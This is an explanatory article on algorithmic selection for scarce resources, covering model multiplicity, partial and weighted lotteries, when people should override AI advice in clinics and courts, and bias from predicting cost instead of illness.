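The formula requires knowing which patients are qualified, but the hospital learns this only a year later. The 10¹³⁹ selections that do this well are only about one in 10¹⁰⁴ of all the ways to choose 250 patients from 1,000, and a random choice would have a utility of about 0.32. Making small random changes to the existing selection doesn't work either. About 88% of the selected patients are qualified, compared with 13% of the rejected ones, so exchanging a random selected patient for a random rejected one loses 0.74 qualified patients on average. A hospital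 that could identify the 101 missed patients in advance would do better than find an equally good selection, because it could give 31 of them the places that went to unqualified patients and reach a utility of 1.

Two of the study's other comparisons rely on the same hindsight. In the comparison by race, the selected Black patients had more chronic illnesses than the selected White patients under every method. The lowest Black-to-White ratio among near-optimal models averaged between 1.12 and 1.19, while an equal-utility selection could reach 0.86. But the researchers built that selection by picking qualified patients in order of how ill they turned out to be. In the comparison by age, averaging the predictions of all near-optimal models selected older patients than a random equal-utility selection would, which is partly what one would expect from any model that uses age to predict illness.

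Jain and colleagues acknowledge that equal-utility selections may be hard to recover from the available information. They want the existence of these selections to prompt hospitals to collect better data, especially on groups whose need the current records understate. A hospital can also use past cases to see which qualified patients its models miss. These are good reasons to count equal-utility selections, even though counting them doesn't give the hospital another selection to use today.

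### How the lotteries work

A lottery gives more people a chance without needing to know who is qualified. Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, proposed the partial lottery that the hospital study later tested. With 500 places for 1,000 patients, it works as follows:

1. One model scores every patient, and the hospital ranks them by score.
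2. The top 375 patients, enough to fill 75% of the places, each get a place.
3. The next 250 patients, ranked 376th to 625th, enter a draw for the other 125 places.
4. The hospital draws one patient at a time. Each patient's chance in a draw is their score divided by the total score of everybody still in the pool.
5. The patients ranked below 625th get nothing.

Suppose three patients with scores of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 compete for two places. Their chances in the first draw are 40%, 33% and 27%. If the patient with 0.6 wins, the chances of the other two in the second draw become 56% and 44%. Before either draw, the three patients' chances of getting a place are about 75%, 68% and 58%.

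A score-weighted lottery puts everybody in the pool. With raw scores as weights, many places would go to people with low scores, simply because there are so many of them. The hospital study therefore also tried weights that rise steeply around a chosen score μ:

weight = 1 / (1 + (odds of the score / odds of μ)^−v), with μ = 1 − k/n

At a selection rate of 25%, μ is 0.75. With v = 2, a score of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.9, and a score of 0.5 gets 0.1. With v = 5, the weights are 0.996 and 0.004, so the lottery comes closer to top-k selection.

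### Small changes in the scores

Top-k selection can turn a tiny change in the scores into a complete change of outcome. In the earlier example with a single place, two models that differed only in the order of the top two scores, 0.51 and 0.49, had utilities of 1 and 0. If the place is instead assigned by a draw between the top two candidates, weighted by their scores, the models' expected utilities are 0.51 and 0.49. This makes the two models almost equally useful, but both are less useful than the better one was under top-k selection.

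The same happens with Models A and B, which put the same twenty people at the top in different orders and had utilities of 0.9 and 0.5 under top-k selection. A weighted lottery among the top twenty would give about 0.74 and 0.66, shrinking the gap from 0.40 to 0.08. Because the lottery lowers the utility of using the better model and raises that of using the worse one, it works like insurance for a hospital that can't tell which model it has.

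In a partial lottery, a patient's chance of selection still changes abruptly at the top and bottom of the pool. With 500 places, the patient ranked 625th has a substantial chance and the patient ranked 626th has none. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026), in *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, tested the effect of these abrupt changes with real reviews from two machine-learning conferences. Under two existing lottery designs, changing one review by a single point could change a paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3.

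They recommend a clipped linear lottery, which has no such edges. The institution multiplies each score by a slope w and adds the same constant b to every result. This gives each candidate's chance of selection, with anything below 0 set to 0 and anything above 1 set to 1. The institution chooses b so that the chances add up to k. In their example with four candidates and two places, w is 2 and b is −0.6. A score of 0.4 gives a 20% chance and a score of 0.7 gives 80%. Candidates who score 0.3 or less have no chance, and those who score 0.8 or more are certain of a place.

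A steeper slope w makes the lottery less stable but reduces how much score it can lose. If one candidate's score changes by δ, the changes in all candidates' chances add up to at most 2wδ. The lottery's expected score per place is at most (1 − k/n)/(4w) below that of top-k selection, or about 0.019 with places for 25% of candidates and a slope of 10. Goldberg and colleagues also prove that no equally stable rule can have a much better worst case. Their guarantee measures quality by the scores, so it does not cover a model whose scores are wrong.

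### What the lotteries cost the hospital

The table shows the hospital study's utilities for several lotteries. The "quarter" lottery is the one described above. The "half" lottery gives half the places to the patients with the top scores and fills the other half by random draw from the next k patients. The last column shows the weighted lottery over everybody, with v = 2.

| Places | Qualified | Top-k selection (average of the four methods) | Partial lottery, quarter | Partial lottery, half | Weighted lottery |
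|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 32% | 0.876 | 0.869 | 0.834 | 0.851 |
| 50% | 32% | 0.604 | 0.599 | 0.593 | 0.601 |
| 25% | 55% | 0.952 | 0.952 | 0.943 | 0.898 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.904 | 0.885 | 0.850 | 0.868 |

Jain and colleagues say the quarter lottery reduces the share of places that go to qualified patients by around 1%. That is fair as an average, but the reduction was zero in the third row and 1.9 percentage points in the fourth. With 500 places, 1.9 points means nine or ten fewer qualified patients in the programme. The stronger lotteries reduced the share by up to about 5 points.

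The utility lost to a lottery depends on how quickly the share of qualified patients falls around the cut-off. Half of the quarter lottery's pool ranks just above the cut-off and half just below. If everyone in the pool had an equal chance, an eighth of all places would move from the upper half to the lower half, and utility would fall by an eighth of the difference between the two halves' shares of qualified patients. A loss of 1.9 points therefore implies a difference of at least 15 points. When qualified patients are plentiful and places are few, as in the third row, almost everybody near the cut-off is qualified and the lottery does not reduce utility. A hospital can estimate this difference from past cases before it decides whether to use a lottery.

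In return, the quarter lottery varied the selection more than near-optimal models did. At a selection rate of 50%, two draws gave the same outcome to 89% of patients, compared with 94% to 99% for two near-optimal models generated by the same method. But the lottery helps only patients near the cut-off. With 250 places, the lottery pool ends at about the 312th-ranked patient, so a qualified patient whom the model ranks 400th still has no chance.

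### The case for randomising

Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that fairness often requires a lottery, even when it somewhat reduces utility. Their first argument relies on the philosopher John Broome's theory of claims. A person has a claim to a good if they have a fairness-based reason to receive it, such as need or merit, and fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. Since a kidney can't be divided, a weighted lottery instead gives each patient a chance in proportion to their claim. If one patient's probability of surviving is 0.51 and another's is 0.49, top-k selection gives the second patient no chance because of a difference of 0.02. Broome finds it implausible that people with equal claims should get equal chances while someone with a slightly weaker claim should get none.

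Jain, Creel and Wilson's second argument is that a partial lottery can reduce repeated rejection. If many employers buy the same screening software, the same applicants fail everywhere. They simulated several decision-makers, each with places for 25% of candidates and slightly different estimates of the candidates' claims. With more than two decision-makers, a partial lottery that gave up 2% of expected utility cut the share of candidates whom all of them rejected by more than 20%. This works only if each decision-maker holds a separate draw.

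A third argument is that scores are uncertain, but a fixed ranking treats small differences between them as though they were real. Jain, Creel and Wilson therefore designed a lottery based on disagreement between models and tested it on Swiss unemployment records. They trained 11 models on random halves of the training data. People whom all the models ranked in the top k got a place. A weighted draw filled the remaining places, with each person's weight equal to the share of models that ranked them in the top k. For random forests, which average many decision trees, this lottery randomised 32% of the places and lowered utility from 64.3% to 64.1%. A lottery around the cut-off that randomised as many places lowered it to 63.7%.

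They add that a lottery may not really reduce utility when the predictions are this uncertain. The Swiss results somewhat support this, but the fourth row of the hospital table does not. There, actual outcomes fell by an average of 1.9 points over 250 runs, which is too large a drop to be chance.

### Objections to randomising

If the scores are correct probabilities, a lottery cannot raise expected utility, because its expected utility is a weighted average over the selections it might produce, and an average is never higher than the best of them. Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) prove a general version of this in *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* and note that it applies to the Swiss National Science Foundation. The foundation estimates the quality of grant proposals with a full probability model, then draws lots among those near the funding line. Under that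 model, the draw can only lower expected utility or leave it unchanged.

They defend lotteries on different grounds, for funders who don't trust any probabilities. Suppose two proposals compete for one grant, and the funder can't say how likely each is to be the better one. If the funder simply picks one, its chance of funding the better proposal could be zero, while a coin toss guarantees a 50% chance. A funder who wants the best worst case should therefore randomise. This argument is weaker for the hospital, which can check its model's probabilities against past outcomes.

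Another objection is that weighted lotteries can themselves be unfair. The philosopher Brad Hooker argued that "a great unfairness would occur" if somebody with a trivial claim won against somebody with a very strong one. Jain, Creel and Wilson apply this to two patients with survival probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and therefore prefer partial lotteries, which leave the strongest and weakest claims out of the draw. That answers Hooker's extreme case, but somebody still has to decide where the draw begins and ends, and people just outside it have the same complaint as before. Kirkpatrick and Eastwood objected more broadly, calling weighted lotteries unacceptable for indivisible goods. Sharadin rejects their objection in *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims*. *A Defence of weighted lotteries in life saving cases* answers similar criticism from Scanlon and Hirose.

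Even a fair lottery may not be the right choice. Broome (1998), in *Kamm on fairness*, holds that tossing a coin is the only fair way to choose between saving five people and saving one, but that one should save the five anyway because the greater good overrides fairness. Anyone who accepts Broome's theory therefore has to weigh the fairness of a lottery against the fact that, in a hospital with 500 places, nine or ten fewer qualified patients would get one.

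*The Case Against Admissions Lotteries*, an essay on American colleges, argues that the flaws of the current system do not justify replacing it with a lottery. Similarly, a hospital might do better to correct its records or add places than to use a lottery. Jain, Creel and Wilson themselves would not randomise decisions in criminal justice, where each defendant's case should be judged separately and not in competition with others.

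The public may not accept a lottery either. Meyer, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of the Fairness Impacts of Multiplicity in Machine Learning*, asked 358 American adults what should happen when two equally good models disagree about a person. Each participant compared pairs of options in one of eight situations, from tumour detection to flight upgrades. Participants chose a random outcome in only 28% of the pairs that included it, though more often for rewards than for punishments. Letting a human expert decide was the most popular option, chosen 80% of the time.

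## When a person makes the final decision

In many clinics and courts, a person makes every final decision and uses the model's predictions only as advice. The model's usefulness then depends on which predictions that person follows, so two models with the same loss can lead to very different decisions.

### From a displayed prediction to a decision

A prediction on a doctor's screen can affect a patient only if the doctor looks at it. The doctor then has to judge how far to trust it, perhaps from the model's stated confidence or its past mistakes. The doctor may also know something the model does not, such as that the patient has stopped taking a prescribed medicine. Finally, the doctor either accepts the prediction or overrides it. If every case ends in one of these two ways, then:

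right decisions = accepted cases where the model is right + overridden cases where the person is right

The model's errors on overridden cases don't appear in this sum, but its loss counts them in full.

Suppose a radiologist reads 50 chest scans and 50 liver scans with help from a model. Model G assigns its answer a probability of 0.8 on every chest scan and is right on 40 of them. On every liver scan it assigns 0.99 and is right. Model H performs on liver scans as G does on chest scans, and on chest scans as G does on liver scans. Both models make ten errors and have an average loss of 0.255 nats per scan. The radiologist catches 80% of the model's errors on chest scans but none on liver scans, and so misses two errors with G and ten with H.

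| | Model G | Model H |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on chest scans | 10 | 0 |
| Errors on liver scans | 0 | 10 |
| Right without the radiologist | 90 | 90 |
| Errors the radiologist corrects | 8 | 0 |
| Right with the radiologist | 98 | 90 |

Model G is right on 90 scans by itself. An improved Model H that made only three errors, all on liver scans, would be right on 97, but the radiologist would still do slightly better with Model G.

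So far the radiologist has left every correct prediction alone. If they also override a tenth of the correct predictions on chest scans, they introduce four errors with Model G and five with Model H. The totals become 94 and 85, so the radiologist improves on Model G's results but makes Model H's worse.

For yes-or-no decisions, let e be the model's error rate, c the share of its errors that the person overrides, and s the share of its correct predictions that the person overrides. Then:

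team accuracy = (1 − e)(1 − s) + e × c

Overriding raises accuracy only if c/s is greater than (1 − e)/e, where e is the model's error rate and c and s are the person's chances of overriding a wrong prediction and a right one. This threshold rises as the model improves, so someone whose overrides help a mediocre model can easily make a good one worse. If the model is wrong 25% of the time, the person must be more than three times as likely to override a wrong prediction as a right one. At 10% the ratio must be above 9, and at 2% it must be above 49.

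### When the less accurate model gives better advice

A less accurate model can be more useful if it gives people information they don't already have. Suppose patients relapse whenever they have stopped taking their medicine and also carry a certain gene, and only then. Of 100 patients, 50 have stopped and 60 carry the gene, and the two facts are unrelated, so 30 relapse.

One model uses pharmacy records and predicts a relapse for everyone who has stopped taking their medicine. It is right about all 50 patients who are still taking it and 30 of the 50 who have stopped, or 80 out of 100. Another model uses genetic tests and predicts a relapse for everyone with a certain gene, and it is right about only 70. But a doctor who asks every patient about their medicine learns nothing from the pharmacy model and still gets 80 right. With the genetic model, the same doctor can get all 100 right by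 predicting a relapse only for patients who have stopped and have the gene.

A more accurate model can also lead to worse decisions by making people less careful. If a model is right on 80 of 100 cases, and a doctor checks them all and corrects 15 of the 20 errors, the final decisions are right in 95 cases. If a new model is right on 92 but the doctor stops checking, the final decisions are right in only 92.

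The doctor may also override the predictions that make the new model better. Suppose ten of 100 patients are young people with serious heart disease. The old model misses all ten but is right about everyone else. The new model finds all ten and makes four errors on other patients, so its accuracy rises from 90% to 96%. If the doctor doesn't believe that young people get heart disease, the doctor overrides those ten diagnoses and accepts the four errors. Then 86 decisions are right, compared with 90 under the old model.

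### Recent trials in clinics

Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, tested a language model in 16 Kenyan clinics. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have three years of medical training, to work with or without OpenAI's GPT-4o, which read their notes and gave advice automatically. Between April and July 2025, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of the 4,693 patients whose officers had the advice and 2.0% of the 4,654 whose officers did not. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the advice, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Failures were so rare that the trial could have missed a modest benefit.

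Experts did find that the advice improved the officers' records, including their diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study of nearly the same tool in the same network of clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom et al., 2025), reported 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. But decisions that experts rate as better do not necessarily make patients measurably healthier.

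The officers also left much of the good advice unused. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the model's most serious alerts and judged 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 20% of cases and partly in 57%, and ignored it in 23%. The panel thought the officer's response was justified in only 28% of cases.

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied whether health workers at two Nigerian clinics could tell good advice from bad. The workers wrote a care plan for each of 660 patients, then revised it after reading a language model's comments. A physician separately examined and treated each patient. The model suggested about 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's and 35% would have moved it further away, with no clear direction for the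 rest. The workers hardly distinguished between helpful and harmful suggestions by this measure, adopting 37% of the changes that would have brought the plan closer and 34% of those that would have moved it further away.

The workers said the advice improved care for 95% of patients. But the physicians, who didn't know which plans had been revised, found errors in 64% of the original plans and about 63% of the revised ones, a difference that could easily be chance. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, however. When academic doctors reviewed the notes of 59 selected patients, the share of plans in which they found errors was 16 percentage points lower for the revised plans.

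Missing information explains some of the bad advice. The model had only what the health worker had written down. When Abaluck and colleagues gave it the physician's notes on the patient's symptoms instead, laboratory test suggestions that would have brought the plan closer to the physician's choices rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and those that would have moved it further away fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Across all types of suggestions, the model still made more than one per patient that would have moved the plan further away.

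### Knowing when to override

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) describes an experiment in which the AI's advice was right in 75% of trials. When participants overrode the advice, they were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Right advice was three times as common as wrong advice, so participants needed to be three times as likely to override wrong advice as right advice to correct as many errors as they introduced. They were less than 1.5 times as likely.

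More detailed advice and explanations led participants to correctly follow or override the AI's advice in 66.9% of trials, up from 61.8%. The share rose because participants followed the AI more often, though they got no better at telling when it was wrong. They would have been correct in 75% of trials if they had followed it every time.

People can also trust a model too much. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports these results:

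| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but when the suggestions were wrong, even very experienced radiologists got most of the mammograms wrong. The researchers chose the suggestions themselves instead of taking them from a real system, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong, so the experiment doesn't show how often radiologists make such mistakes in practice.

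Experience also limits how much people gain from good advice. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians diagnose rare blood diseases but did not help specialists. Biased suggestions greatly reduced the benefit.

An institution could use a rule to choose between the human's answer and the model's, instead of letting people decide when to override. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, with GPT-5-mini and over 420 people without special expertise. The tasks included answering questions about long texts and detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of items, and the majority answer of the human participants was right on 49.9%. The best rule, which used the human answer only when the model's confidence was low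 enough, was right on 69.3%. Its 0.4-point gain over the model alone could be due to chance.

A larger gain was possible. The model was wrong and the humans were right on 8.9% of items, so a rule that always chose correctly between them would have reached nearly 78%. But the model was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so a rule could not use its confidence to identify those items.

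Xu and colleagues also showed participants the model's two most likely answers on the items where it was least confident. Participants' accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone. The increase was 17.4 percentage points on items the model had answered correctly. On items it had answered incorrectly, where human help was most needed, the increase was only 5.3 points and could be due to chance.

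Human and model judgements can complement each other when their errors differ. *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, from the Max Planck Society, describes an analysis of over 40,000 diagnoses of more than 2,100 realistic written cases. Mixed groups of people and AI models were more accurate than either alone because their different errors cancelled out. This advantage may shrink if a doctor sees the model's answer first and repeats its mistakes.

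### Judges and risk scores

Judges who see risk scores often disagree with them. In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides whether to release an arrested person without a deposit or to require cash bail. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) randomly chose the cases in which the judge saw a recommendation based on the Public Safety Assessment. This tool uses a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history to score the risk that they will miss court or commit a new crime.

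Measuring whether the judge's decisions improved is difficult, because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved if released without it. The number of unnecessary cash bail decisions is the number of people who would have behaved well if released without a deposit, minus the number whom the judge did release that way and who behaved well. Researchers can count only the second number. Random assignment makes the first number about the same share of cases with and without the recommendation, so it cancels out when researchers compare the two groups. They can therefore estimate the difference between the groups' rates of unnecessary cash bail without knowing either rate.

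The judge's decisions matched the recommendation in 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and in 75.5% when the judge had. Seeing it did not significantly change the judge's error rate. In this trial, always following the recommendation would have produced significantly more errors about missed court dates and new violent crime than the judge's decisions did, mainly because it would have required cash bail from more people who would have behaved well.

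A more accurate tool might have made more difference, but only if the judge had followed it. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviewed the research on AI in courts and concluded that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

### The meta-analysis of human and AI combinations

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. The paper reports the differences in standard deviations, using Hedges' g.

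| Comparison | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Combination against people alone | +0.64 |
| Combination against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| The same, when people outperformed the AI | +0.46 |
| The same, when the AI outperformed people | −0.54 |

On average, people did better with AI advice than without it, but worse than whichever of the person or the AI was better alone. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination outperformed both. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

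One experiment used the same design for two tasks, and the AI was right 73% of the time on each. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help. On photographs of birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. The accuracy of the final decisions therefore differed by 21 percentage points between tasks on which the AI was equally accurate, although much of this difference reflects how good people were at each task.

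The results varied greatly between experiments, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) warns that most of the AI systems were classifiers that predate current language models. The averages may therefore not apply to today's systems. But newer experiments by Xu and colleagues and in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* show that people still have trouble deciding when to override the AI.

### Is the most accurate model the best teammate?

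Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that developers should train an advisory model for the performance of the whole team. In their set-up, a person either accepts the model's recommendation or solves the case personally. A right decision earns 1, a wrong one costs β, and solving the case costs an extra λ in effort. If the person is right with probability a when solving a case, they do best to accept whenever the model's confidence is at least:

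a − λ/(1 + β)

In the main experiments, a and β are 1 and λ is 0.5. The person accepts at a confidence of 0.75 or more and otherwise earns 0.5 by solving the case. Two invented, well-calibrated models show why the more accurate one may be less useful:

| | Model J | Model K |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence and accuracy on 50 easier cases | 80% | 85% |
| Confidence and accuracy on 50 harder cases | 74% | 55% |
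| Overall accuracy | 77% | 70% |
| Loss (nats) | 0.537 | 0.555 |
| Utility per case | 0.55 | 0.60 |

The person solves all the harder cases without a model's help, so Model J's advantage on those cases doesn't improve the final decisions. Model K is better on the cases where the person relies on a model.

Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with simulated users on two artificial data sets and four real ones: two on credit, one on reoffending and one on deaths in hospital. For each data set they trained a linear model and a small neural network, first on cross-entropy and then on expected team utility. Training on expected team utility raised that measure in 10 of the 12 comparisons, but it lowered the utility of the actual decisions in nine, including all eight on real data.

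The two measures differ because expected utility depends on the model's stated confidence. A correct recommendation that the person accepts counts as 0.6 if the model's confidence is 0.8, and as 0.9 if it is 0.95, but the decision earns 1 either way. A model can therefore raise its expected utility by becoming more confident, without improving any decision.

On simplified versions of the data, Bansal and colleagues also searched exhaustively for the linear model with the best actual utility. On new cases from the four real data sets, its utility minus that of the cross-entropy model ranged from −0.016 to +0.007. Ordinary training therefore produced models about as good for the team on these data sets, although the paper is right that the most accurate model need not be the best teammate. The simulated users also had the same accuracy on every case, so the kind of difference that separated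 Model G from Model H could not arise.

### Do large gains in accuracy carry through?

The formula for team accuracy supports the view that these complications matter little when one model is much more accurate than another, as long as people's behaviour stays the same. Each percentage point of extra model accuracy then adds 1 − s − c points to team accuracy. If people override 30% of wrong predictions and 20% of right ones, team accuracy rises by half as much as model accuracy.

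The share of an AI's accuracy advantage that carries over to people's decisions seems to vary widely. On the fake hotel reviews, the AI was 18 percentage points more accurate than people alone, and its advice raised their accuracy by 14 points. A 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* found a much smaller share. The trial gave 50 physicians written cases to diagnose. The language model alone scored 16 points higher than physicians without it, but physicians who could use it had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for those who couldn't.

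Better ways of using the model may increase this share. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites work suggesting that doctors benefit more when they receive training in AI or when the model is part of a collaborative diagnostic process.

These studies compare people who have advice with people who don't. To choose between two models, an institution would need to test both with similar users on similar cases. About 66 cases per model could be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between Model G (98%) and Model H (90%), but detecting a difference of 1 percentage point at about 90% accuracy would require roughly 6,900 cases per model.

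## When the predicted quantity is not the benefit

Every example so far has used a model that predicts the outcome the institution cares about. Real records often lack that outcome. They contain medical bills but not health, or clicks but not satisfaction, so developers train the model on a proxy label. Even if the model predicts this label perfectly and everybody follows its recommendations, the places may go to the wrong people.

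### Predicting cost instead of illness

The hospital records that Jain and colleagues used come from a well-known study by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019). *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million people in the United States each year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile of scores for its extra-care programme. It referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors, who considered whether the programme would help.

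The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm did not use race. It used each patient's insurance claims from one year to predict their total medical costs in the next, and the hospital treated the result as a measure of medical need. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the scores with both costs and health:

| | Black patients | White patients |
|---|---|---|
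| Average cost the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Average cost the following year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic illnesses, at the 97th percentile of scores | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated as a prediction of cost for both Black and White patients. But at the same score, Black patients were considerably sicker. This happened because Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several explanations, including practical obstacles to getting care, lower trust in the health system and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. A more accurate prediction of cost would not have removed the bias, because the costs understated Black patients' needs.

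To measure the disparity, the researchers simulated a fairer selection. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the share of selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation relied on hindsight, much like the equal-utility selections in the hospital study, because it used the illnesses patients turned out to have.

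Another experiment shows more clearly what a developer could have achieved in advance. Obermeyer and colleagues trained models in the same way on different labels and tested them on held-out patients. Among the 3% of patients with the highest scores, 14.1% were Black when the label was total cost and 26.7% when it was the number of chronic conditions that flared up that year. Changing the label therefore nearly doubled the share of Black patients, although it was still well below 46.5%.

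Standard performance figures showed little of this difference. The 3% of patients ranked highest by the cost model accounted for 16.5% of all costs, compared with 12.1% for the illness model's top 3%. This was the largest performance gap between the models on any outcome. Anyone comparing the two on cost would have chosen the cost model. The Society of Actuaries also evaluated the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, by how accurately they predicted cost.

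The doctors who reviewed the referrals did not correct much of the bias either. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. In a simulation that drew patients at random from those with similar scores, the share was 18.3%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Enrolling the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have raised the share to 29.2%.

### Why a lower loss does not help

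The n/k bound on lost utility can include the effect of a poor label. Suppose a programme is meant for people who will become seriously ill, but its model predicts who will have high medical costs. For each person, let β be the true probability of serious illness, η the true probability of high costs, and p the model's prediction. The error that matters is |β − p|, which is at most |β − η| + |η − p|. The earlier argument then gives:

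loss of utility per place ≤ (n/k) × (mean |β − η| + √(excess loss / 2))

A better model reduces only the square-root term. The average gap between β and η depends on the label, so it remains even if the model's excess loss is zero. For example, if the two probabilities differ by 0.2 for a tenth of patients and agree for the rest, the average gap is 0.02. With places for 25% of patients, the label alone can lower utility by up to 0.08, far more than the average differences between the near-optimal models in the hospital simulations.

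Top-k selection uses only the order, so the gap between η and β would do no harm if η were always half of β, for example. In the hospital, the gap did harm because cost understated illness by different amounts for different people.

### Choosing among several reasonable targets

Predicting cost was defensible, because the care programme was partly meant to save money and patients with high future costs might benefit most. But such programmes work mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on primary care and help at home. A developer could therefore also defend predicting only avoidable costs, from emergency visits and hospital stays, or predicting chronic illness directly.

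Many institutions have to choose what to predict. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, give the example of an employer who could rank applicants for a sales job by predicted sales or by how much customers would enjoy dealing with them. A lender has to decide how many missed payments count as a default. Some institutions combine several targets. The Allegheny Housing Assessment, which prioritizes homeless people for housing, adds the predicted probabilities of inpatient mental health treatment, a jail booking, and at least four emergency visits within a year.

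Watson-Daniels and colleagues call a weighted combination of predictions an index model. Dollars and illnesses cannot be added directly, so they first put the predictions on a common scale, such as standard deviations above the average. They then take a weighted average, with weights that add up to 1. Suppose one patient is 2.0 standard deviations above average on predicted cost and 1.0 on predicted illness, and another is 1.2 above on cost and 1.6 on illness. Even if all these predictions are accurate, the first patient ranks higher when the weight on cost is above about 0.43, and the second ranks higher when it is below.

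To see how much the choice matters, Watson-Daniels and colleagues calculated the highest and lowest rank that each patient could reach under any set of weights. Multi-target ambiguity is the share of patients whose range crosses the cut-off, so that whether they are selected depends on the weights. For comparison, the researchers also measured each target's top-k ambiguity, the share of selected patients who would lose their place under some near-optimal model of that target.

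They applied both measures to the released hospital data, using linear models. Top-k ambiguity was slightly above 2% for total cost and just above 1% for chronic illness, and it levelled off as the loss tolerance increased. Multi-target ambiguity across total cost, avoidable cost and chronic illness was nearly 5%. The paper defines the single-target figures as shares of the selected patients and the multi-target figure as a share of all patients, so dividing one by the other would be misleading. Since only a minority of patients are selected, a common denominator would probably widen the gap.

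A loss tolerance does not prevent this kind of disagreement, because it can only be used to compare models that predict the same label. Errors in predicting dollars and errors in predicting illnesses have no common scale. Watson-Daniels and colleagues point out that the Rashomon set does not extend naturally to several targets, because no single model serves as the reference.

They also compared the patients in the top 3% under each target. The share of each outcome that these patients accounted for differed by less than 5 percentage points between models, but the share of them who were Black differed by more than 10 points. An index that weighted total cost at 0.05 and chronic illness at 0.95 produced the highest share of Black patients while still capturing each outcome reasonably well. But the researchers chose those weights to maximise that share, so the result does not establish that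 the selected patients would benefit more from the programme.

When the hospital selects the top 10% of patients, more than half of those selected are the same under every index model, whatever its weights. The hospital could give those patients places immediately and debate which target to use only for the remaining places.

### Risk is not the same as benefit

A model that predicts illness perfectly still does not tell the hospital whom its programme would help. Suppose the programme would lower one patient's risk of a medical crisis from 0.80 to 0.75 and another's from 0.50 to 0.20:

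| Risk without help | Risk with help | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Ranking by risk gives the place to the patient with a risk of 0.80, although the other patient would gain six times as much. With 100 patients of each type and 100 places, ranking by risk prevents five crises on average, while ranking by the reduction in risk prevents 30.

The hospital study's measure of utility would score the wrong ranking higher here. If "qualified" means that a patient would have a crisis without help, ranking by risk has an expected utility of 0.80 and ranking by the reduction has 0.50. The measure assumes that every qualified patient gains equally from a place, which is false in this example.

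Ranking by risk works if the benefit rises with the risk. If the programme removed a quarter of everyone's risk, the two patients' risks would fall by 0.20 and 0.125, so the patient at higher risk should get the place. Obermeyer and colleagues note that health systems make this assumption when they predict need in order to find the patients who will benefit. The assumption is plausible for some programmes, but a patient can be too ill for extra appointments to make much difference.

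Benefit is harder to estimate than risk because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without help. Ordinary records can mislead, since doctors may have given more help to patients who were already getting worse. A randomised experiment removes this bias, but its estimates can still be noisy. In a group of 400 similar patients whose risk is about 0.5, the estimated risk has a standard error of 0.025. If half of them receive help, the estimated difference between the two halves has a standard error of about 0.05. This is twice as large, although the benefit is usually much smaller than the risk. A hospital with little experimental data might still do better to rank patients by risk.

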